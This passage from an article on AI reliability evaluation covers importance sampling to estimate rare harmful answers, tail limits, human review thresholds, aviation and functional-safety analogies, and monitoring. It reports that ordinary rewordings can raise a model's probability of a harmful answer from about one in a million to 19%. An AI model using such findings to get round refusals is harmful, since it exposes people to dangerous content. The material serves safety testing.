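The researchers acknowledge that the method has limits. With only ten points, another sample of requests could give a noticeably different line, and the forecasts come without a measure of uncertainty. A small test may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. The deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion would extend the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked a forecast over that range. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, but people seeking harmful answers adapt their requests to whatever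 the model refuses.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Using one fixed sentence to represent all harmful answers was a weakness, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. Angell and colleagues set out to measure the probability of any harmful answer to a given request, starting with repeated sampling. They put 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five small open models, without adding any tricks to get round the models' safeguards. For each request, they collected the single answer each model gives when its randomness is turned off, then 10,000 random answers from each model. A separate model judged which answers were harmful.

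| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also changed with the number of answers sampled. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on single answers, Llama did better on a small number of random answers, and Qwen was ahead after 1,000 answers per request. A buyer who compared the two on a standard benchmark would have missed this change.

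The last column needs careful reading because the judge can also be wrong. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to give at least one to 63% of requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower error rate, since the rate would be only about two in 100,000 even if every flag on Olmo's answers were false. But the judge could still make more mistakes with another model's style of answer.

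### Importance sampling

Taking 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and still too few for a one-in-a-million failure. Importance sampling, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events, reduces the number. The tester draws answers from an altered model that gives harmful answers much more often, and then gives each harmful answer a weight that corrects for the alteration:

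estimated probability = (1/k) × sum over the k answers of h(x) × p(x) / q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. Answer x makes up a share q(x) of the samples on average, and each occurrence has weight p(x)/q(x), so its average contribution is p(x), the same as if the samples came from the original model.

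Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer one time in 10,000 on average, and the altered model gives it 20% of the time. Each appearance in the altered model's answers counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. The harmful answer will appear about 100 times in 500 answers from the altered model, so the estimate will be about 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.0001, which is the correct probability for the original model. Five hundred answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of not including it.

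This example has only one harmful answer, and plain sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to be as precise. Real harmful answers vary in wording and have enormously different weights, so the saving is smaller. Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They found similar savings for excessive agreement with the user and for made-up facts, and the savings were greatest where the fault was rarest.

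Altering the model more strongly produces more failures, but they may be failures that the original model would almost never produce. If the altered model hardly ever gives some kind of harmful answer that the original does give, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high because a single such answer carries a huge weight.

The estimates are also hard to check when the failure rate is very low. For a true rate of one in 1,000, even 10,000 answers give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Some published estimates are below one in a billion, which direct sampling could not confirm.

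### The effect of rewording

The researchers then used the estimate that took less computation to test how rewording a request changes the probability of a harmful answer. For 309 of the requests, a language model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings each, which were not meant to make a harmful answer more likely. The probability often changed by several powers of ten. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. For the same request, Qwen2.5-7B's rose from one in 5,000 to 45%.

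These are the largest of 25 values, so a typical rewording has a smaller effect. Still, a very low estimate for one exact wording offers little protection if users will phrase the request in dozens of ways. It makes more sense to assess the underlying request by testing many wordings of it.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst result among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were close to the observed results. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could fall in both groups. Predicting results for new kinds of request would be harder.

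The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, which a company renting a closed model doesn't have. The tests covered only small models that answer immediately, without extended reasoning or tools.

### Earlier and later methods

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried importance sampling on language models in a 2024 study by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton. They estimated how often random text would make a tiny model produce one chosen word or word fragment. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling, in which the researchers altered the inputs and left the model unchanged, did best.

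ARC also tested methods that can estimate a failure rate without finding any failures. They fit a distribution to the numbers inside the model and calculate how often the failure would occur if that distribution held. These methods were less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling, and they could be the only option when failing inputs are practically impossible to find.

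More recently, Pernice and Aranguri created a series of intermediate models between the model being tested and a less safe version of it. They measure how often the intermediate models comply with a harmful request, then extrapolate to the model being tested. If the rate falls tenfold with each equal step, from 30% to 3% to 0.3%, the extrapolation predicts 0.03% at the next step. On one small model, Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling and did better than importance sampling.

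That comparison measured how well each method separated requests the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. A method can do this well and still get the rates wrong. Pernice and Aranguri also acknowledge that the straight line is only a pattern they observed, which may not hold elsewhere. Importance sampling doesn't assume a straight line, and its estimates are correct on average provided the altered model can give every harmful answer that the original can.

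### One failure in a billion hours

All these methods use information beyond the count of failures, such as word probabilities or a less safe version of the same model. For a complete system, such as an aircraft's flight controls, engineers often know only how many hours it has run and how many times it has failed. Two 1993 papers argued that this kind of testing can never show that a system meets the failure rates required of the most critical systems, which can be as low as one failure in a billion hours.

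Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA based their case on the time testing would take. To show a failure rate below one per billion hours with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. One system running day and night would take about 342,000 years to reach that total, and 1,000 copies would take about 342 years. If engineers change the software to fix a fault, they have a new system, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

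Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated that if a system has run for some period without failure, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for the same period again without failure. Ten thousand hours without failure therefore justify moderate confidence about the next 10,000 hours, but provide hardly any evidence about the next billion.

### Driving miles

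Self-driving cars are the best-known example of this problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows the mileage needed to support three claims, and how long 100 cars would take to cover it, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour.

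| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| The rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

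The first row uses the rule of three again. For the second row, the uncertainty in a count of x events is about 1.96 × √x, which is 20% of x when x is 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles. The third row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the difference if it exists.

At the time, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. The same project, now Waymo, had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have reached 275 million in July.

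That doesn't settle the question of deaths. The 275 million miles must be free of deaths, but Waymo's published rates combine fatal crashes with those that cause serious injuries. The software also changed as the miles accumulated, so the total covers a series of systems. The national death rate is a poor benchmark for a fleet that operates in a few cities, and Waymo itself advises against using national averages. At the mid-2026 pace, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take about another 43 years, although a growing fleet would get there sooner.

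Waymo's cars have already driven enough miles to measure the rates of more frequent events. Waymo reports that they had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had on the same streets. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

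Soon after the RAND report appeared, the safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested in an email discussion, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), that crashes might be a better measure than deaths. He said that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, and that seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016) replied that the driverless cars would have to meet the same range of conditions as cars driven by people, and equally often.

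The argument also assumes that crashes are, on average, about as deadly with a computer driving as with a person. They may be less deadly or more deadly. For example, a car that almost never bumps into anything while parking could still fail to recognize a stationary truck on a fast road.

### Evidence other than testing

Engineers put some systems into service even though no test could demonstrate the required failure rates, so they must rely on other evidence. The most general reply to the two 1993 papers is that engineers always know something about a system before they test it. A new system may share a design with one that has worked for decades, or engineers may have proved that parts of it are correct.

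Such prior evidence helps only to a limited extent. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours. If the alternative is a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, a test of 100,000 hours without failure practically rules it out. If the alternative is one in a million hours, a failure-free test of 10,000 hours lowers its probability only from 10% to 9.9%. The average of the two possible rates, weighted by their probabilities, is then about one failure in ten million hours, 100 times the target of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers who claim such a low rate after a feasible test must have been nearly convinced of it beforehand.

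The second reply is to use redundant systems. If two systems each fail on one case in 10,000 and a disaster requires both to fail, 30,000 passes are enough to check each of them. If their failures are independent, the disaster happens once in 100 million cases. But if only 1% of the failures are shared, it happens about once in a million, 100 times as often. Butler and Finelli objected that demonstrating that much independence takes about as much testing as demonstrating the low failure rate directly. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had asked people to write 27 versions of the same program separately, and the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

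The objection is weaker when the two safeguards work in completely different ways. A strangely phrased customer request is unlikely to make a fixed spending limit in payment software fail, but an outage or a configuration mistake could still disable the limit just when the model goes wrong.

The third reply is simulation, which Kalra and Paddock recommend as one alternative. A computer can simulate billions of miles, and engineers can concentrate on dangerous situations and weight the results by how often they occur, as in importance sampling. However, the resulting estimate covers only the situations included in the simulation. If engineers leave out a situation that arises once in ten million miles and kills someone half the time, the real cars will cause five extra deaths per 100 million miles. That is more than four times the human rate in the RAND report, and further runs of the same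 simulation would not reveal the omission.

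## Turning tail measures into a deployment decision

If an agent handles a million requests a day and exactly meets a limit on its 95th percentile, 50,000 requests a day can still have defects above the limit. A company could accept that if each one delays a customer by a few seconds, but not if each one exposes a medical record. The company therefore has to set the limit according to how much harm a failure does, how much people use the system, and whether the damage can be undone.

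### Working back from tolerable harm

The company can start from the number of harmful failures it is willing to tolerate:

highest acceptable failure rate = tolerable harmful failures / (exposure × share of failures that nobody corrects in time).

Suppose the deployer issues a million refunds a day and would tolerate ten uncorrected errors above $500 a day. If a later check catches 90% of such errors before the money leaves, the agent can make 100 of them a day, or one in 10,000 refunds. The 99.99th percentile of error size across all refunds must therefore be at most $500. The table applies the same calculation to three sizes of error, with invented tolerances. The last column gives the number of test cases the agent would have to complete without a failure to support the claim that it meets each limit.

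| Size of error | Tolerable uncorrected errors | Share corrected in time | Highest acceptable rate | Passes needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10 | 25,000 a day | 50% | 5% | 59 |
| Above $500 | 10 a day | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| Above $50,000 | 1 in ten years | none | 1 in 3.65 billion | about 11 billion |

A p95 limit suits only the smallest errors. The company can test for the errors in the middle row with some effort. Testing for those in the last row would take 30 years of refunds, so the company should use a control outside the model to block refunds above $50,000.

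The acceptable rate also depends on exposure. In a pilot with 1,000 refunds a day, the agent could be wrong by more than $500 on 10% of refunds and stay within ten uncorrected errors a day. At a million refunds a day, the acceptable rate is 1,000 times lower, so a successful pilot doesn't justify a full launch.

Deployers need separate evidence for the share of failures corrected in time. A second model may miss the same errors as the first, and finding a leaked record an hour later doesn't undo the leak. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, distinguish preventing failures before deployment from recovering from them afterwards. For recovery, Pan and colleagues suggest measuring how long people take to detect and repair a failure, how often they can reverse it, and what share of unsafe actions the controls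 stop before those actions affect anything outside the system. They would require human approval for irreversible actions until those controls have worked in the field.

They also give a simple measure of risk, the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. This is a mean, so it can hide the few catastrophic failures that Pan and colleagues expect from agents.

### Two limits for aircraft navigation

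Aviation regulators have long combined a percentile with a separate limit on rare, severe errors. At some airports, aircraft must approach along a narrow path between mountains or buildings. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Approval Guidance for RNP Procedures with AR* (2011) explains what an airline needs to fly these approaches. A required navigation performance (RNP) of 0.3 means that the aircraft stays within 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres) of its path 95% of the time, and that its equipment alerts the pilot when the aircraft can't meet that standard.

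The International Civil Aviation Organization's older *Manual on Required Navigation Performance (RNP)* applies its 95% requirement to the flight time "on any portion of any single flight". An airline therefore can't offset one aircraft that strays by flying 19 others precisely. A company could likewise require an agent to meet its p95 limit on every type of task, not just across all requests.

Under the 95% figure alone, an aircraft could spend one minute in 20 outside the limit, at any distance from its path. The FAA therefore also considers the probability that the aircraft leaves the obstacle clearance volume, the space around the path that must be free of obstacles. On these approaches, the volume extends to twice the RNP value on each side of the path. Aircraft that rely mainly on satellite navigation can comply by meeting detailed equipment and operating requirements. For other designs,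 the FAA limits the probability directly.

The separate limit is needed because the p95 does not determine how often much larger errors occur. Suppose three aircraft have the same p95, each staying within the RNP value exactly 95% of the time. If the first aircraft's sideways errors follow a bell curve, it will be more than twice that distance from its path about one time in 11,000. The figure is one in 400 for the second if its errors follow an exponential distribution, and one in 80 for the third if its errors have a 1/x² tail.

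The FAA uses a 99.7% limit for height. Its formula gives about 150 feet for an aircraft 1,000 feet above sea level, descending at 3 degrees with RNP 0.3.

The FAA also grants permission in stages. An airline normally starts with the less demanding RNP 0.3 approaches, for at least 90 days and 100 approaches in each type of aircraft. The FAA then reviews the airline's monitoring reports before allowing it to fly the more demanding ones. A hundred approaches without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 3%, so this trial can reveal practical problems but can't show that an aircraft will almost never leave the protected space. Showing that requires evidence about the equipment. If the airline changes the software or hardware, it needs approval again.

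### Target failure rates

Functional safety engineering deals with protective functions, such as a valve that opens automatically when tank pressure gets too high. According to the National Academies, engineers first identify the hazards and assess how likely and serious each one is. They then set requirements for the safeguards, verify them, and monitor the system in use.

The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions. The target for each level depends on how often the function has to act.

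| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

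Suppose the tank would burst once in ten years without the valve, and the operator can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The valve can then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which is a SIL 2 requirement. A worse accident would have a lower tolerable frequency and might require SIL 3 or 4.

An agent that handles a million requests a day is in constant use, so the hourly targets would apply to it. Even the least strict target, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, amounts to one in about 4 billion requests. No company could test an agent to that standard. A company could instead apply the target to the payment software that blocks large refunds, and treat the agent as the hazard the software protects against.

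### How much human review an agent needs

Companies often have people check some of an agent's work. In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, propose a method for deciding how much to check. The company deploying the agent defines success and sets a reliability target. It then uses one set of cases to find the cheapest review rule that meets the target, and tests that rule, unchanged, on a separate set.

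The researchers tried this on audits of patient records. An agent might have to decide whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It had to find the time of the scan and the relevant blood tests, apply the clinical standard, and answer yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". It also stated how confident it was. Under the review rule, the company accepts answers at or above a chosen confidence and sends the rest to a clinician:

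reliability = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy.

No clinicians took part. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right.

The researchers ran 16 agents on 750 cases. They chose confidence thresholds for sending cases to review using half the cases, then tested them on the other half. For a reliability target of 76%, they picked the threshold that needed the least review while reaching at least 81% reliability on the first half. The threshold qualified if the lower confidence bound on its reliability in the second half was at least 76%. They added the five-point margin because a threshold chosen for its good results usually does worse on new cases. Over a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds qualified with the margin and only 46% without it.

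| Agent | Accuracy alone (first half) | Sent to review | Reliability | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Qualified |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Qualified |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Failed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Qualified with full review only |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted which of its answers were right. Sonnet 5 was correct on about 84% of the answers the rule accepted, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4, even though the rule accepted more of Sonnet 5's answers.

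The size of the gap depends on the target. At a target of 71%, the two agents needed nearly the same amount of review (12.0% and 12.5%), though GPT-5.4 narrowly failed to qualify. At 80%, they needed 41.6% and 59.2%. The amount of review also changes in jumps, because a threshold can only separate confidence levels that the agent uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five confidence levels, and no threshold short of full review reached the target.

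The assumption about reviewers is the weakest part of the study. GPT-5.4 still qualifies if reviewers are right on only 80.5% of cases, but GPT-5.6-Luna qualifies only if they are right on at least 89.0%. Reviewers receive the cases that the agent was unsure about, which may be hard for people too. Chatrath and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Lowering the assumed accuracy from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review, over all agents and targets, from 53.0% to 76.3%. A hospital would need to measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on any of these figures.

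The definition of success mattered almost as much. In 21.9% of runs, the agent made a disqualifying mistake in how it did the work, sometimes while reaching the right answer. Counting those runs as failures raised the average review rate from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, the review rates for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from about 38% to 100%, which left them with no workable setting. The paper's text describes Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 as undeployable under this definition too, but both qualify in its results, with review rates of 41.6% and 46.9%.

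GLM-5.2 failed under the easier definition but passed under the stricter one. The stricter definition led to a more cautious threshold, which sent 44.8% of the agent's cases to reviewers instead of 10.9%. Whether an agent qualifies therefore means little unless the company also knows how much of the work people do.

### Adding a limit on the tail mean

A 76% target allows nearly a quarter of audits to be wrong and counts every error equally. When some errors are much worse than others, Chatrath and colleagues also allow a limit on the tail mean. The defect is then measured as a loss, such as the severity of a failed action or the cost of fixing it. They describe this procedure but report no results from it.

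The company has to set the loss scale, the share of cases in the tail, the limit and the confidence level before it looks at the held-out results. Otherwise it could adjust them until its preferred agent passed. Refund agent B from the three-system example would pass if the company raised the limit from $15 to $21 after the test.

The agent passes if an upper confidence bound on its tail mean is within the limit. The researchers calculate this bound with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. A program draws cases at random from the test results, allowing repeats, until it has a sample as large as the original. It calculates the tail mean of this sample and repeats the process many times. For 95% confidence, the bound is the value that 95% of these tail means do not exceed. The program draws cases from the same patient or customer as a group, and it does the same with repeated runs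 of one task.

Chatrath and colleagues warn that the tail may contain too few cases for a useful estimate. In their held-out set of 375 cases, the worst 5% is about 19 and the worst 1% is fewer than four. They recommend reporting how many cases the estimate depends on. If the bound is too imprecise, the company should conclude that it has too little evidence and leave the limit where it is.

Another weakness of the bootstrap is that it can't draw an error that never occurred in the test. A test of 1,000 refunds has a 37% chance of missing system C's rare $1,001 error. Every bootstrap sample then has a tail mean of $1, so the supposed 95% bound is also $1, although the true tail mean is $21. If the test contains one such error, the bound is $61. The bound would therefore be too low in more than a third of tests. Bounds that allow for an unseen error up to a known maximum avoid this problem,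 although they are much higher. For rare and severe losses, a company should use such a bound or limit the loss directly.

### Finding failures the test left out

A qualification test covers only the failures somebody thought to include. Pan and colleagues therefore begin with failure mode and effects analysis, an established method in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and the causes, warning signs and controls for each. For an agent's unsafe actions, the causes include excessive permissions, the warning signs include an attempted destructive command, and the controls include independent approval and a way to reverse the action.

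The analysis covers failures at four levels: technical components, the agent's cycle of planning and acting, its conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. Some failures appear only when the parts work together. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Testing the language model alone would not reveal this failure. The analysis can also show which defects need their own limit.

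After deployment, the company records each failure with its severity, the system version, the exposure and any correction, so that it can check whether the corrections worked. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with the California self-driving data. Cruise's disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's also seemed to fall, by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied twice as much as independent events would. Once the researchers allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's trend from no change. A company that assumes its failures are independent can easily mistake a few months with fewer failures for a real improvement.

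### When the evidence expires

Test results apply to the system that produced them. Pan and colleagues say a company should document every change to the model, prompt, policy, tools or workflow and retest whatever the change affects. They also apply this to systems that modify themselves, treating each change the system keeps as a new version that needs independent testing.

It is often unclear which parts a change affects, because one new sentence in a prompt could alter an agent's behavior on any request. Retesting everything is safer but can be expensive, especially if supporting the claim takes 30,000 test cases and the model's provider releases an update every few months.

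Chatrath and colleagues offer rules that limit how much of the evaluation the company must repeat after a change. If only the reliability target, the cost of review or the assumption about reviewers changes, the company can recalculate from existing results. If the definition of success changes, it can rescore the saved runs if they contain everything the new definition requires. If the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes substantially, the company has to run the agent again. If it changes the review rule after seeing the held-out results, it needs new held-out cases.

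### Monitoring a percentile after release

Users and their requests can change even if the system doesn't, so a p95 limit needs continued monitoring. The simplest way is to count the cases that exceed the limit and check whether they make up more than 5% of the total. A count is easier to test statistically than the percentile itself, and the company can add up counts from different days.

The average of daily p95s is not generally the p95 for the whole period. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day for ten days. Every refund is off by $1, except for 400 on one day that are off by $100. The average of the ten daily p95s is $10.90, but the p95 for the whole period is $1, because only 4% of the errors were large. The company should store the number of errors in each size range, and look at the worst day as well as the whole period.

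A daily check with a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce about 18 false alarms a year. The betting score that allows a tester to stop early can also work as an alarm if it rises with failures instead of passes. The company multiplies the score by 1.95 if an error exceeds the limit and by 0.95 if it does not. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20, again with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the cases are independent. If the true rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the score will reach 20 after roughly 150 cases. A long run of good results would leave the score too low to react quickly, so the company needs to restart it regularly. With monthly restarts, the company should expect less than one false alarm a year.

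Rare failures are much harder to monitor than common ones. If people check 1,000 cases a day and the failure rate is one in 10,000, they will find one failure every ten days on average. If the rate doubles, they will find one every five days, and it could take months to be sure of the change. To notice sooner, the deployer would have to check every case automatically or look for earlier signs of trouble. Pan and colleagues suggest tracking changes in the inputs, tool errors, unusual sequences of actions, and how often people overrule the agent.

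All of this assumes that somebody can tell when the agent is wrong. In a test the correct refund is known, but in use a company may learn of an error only if the customer complains. Customers are more likely to report a refund that is $500 too small than one that is $500 too large. Having people check a random sample of cases would correct that bias, at least for errors common enough to appear in the sample.

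### When the limit becomes a target

One objection to acceptance limits is Goodhart's law: people will work to meet the limit instead of reducing the harm it stands for. A team that has to meet a p95 can neglect the worst 5% of cases. It can also change what counts as a defect, leave difficult requests out of the test, or send so much work to reviewers that the agent hardly matters, as happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even a well-meaning team will drift toward meeting the limit instead of reducing harm if it tries many versions and keeps those that pass.

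Several limits are harder to game than one. An agent that has to meet limits on its p95, its tail mean and its use of human review can't easily pass by making its worst errors larger or by handing everything to people. But adding limits makes it more likely that an acceptable agent will be rejected. If such an agent has a 10% chance of failing each of three independent tests, it has a 27% chance of failing at least one.

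It also helps if the people who build the agent do not choose the test cases or see them in advance. Chatrath and colleagues want an independent reviewer to check that the cases represent the actual work and that the scoring is valid. A spending limit in the payment software is even harder to game, because it restricts the loss itself rather than a measurement of it. The objection is strongest for harms that nobody can cap this way, such as bad medical advice, where the company depends on measurements alone.

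### What regulators ask for

General rules for AI give little guidance on which measure to use. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. The Act doesn't prescribe a percentile or a tail mean. In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. Pan and colleagues describe a 2026 draft from NIST that divides an evaluation into four stages: stating objectives, designing tests for the context, measuring, and questioning the evidence.

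Rules for particular industries can be much more specific. Aircraft navigation equipment has to meet the 95% accuracy requirement whether or not it uses machine learning. The Basel Committee's expected-shortfall rule covers a bank's trading losses, including losses on trades an AI system chose, but not its customer-service chatbot. For a chatbot or refund agent, the company usually has to choose and justify both the measure and the limit itself.
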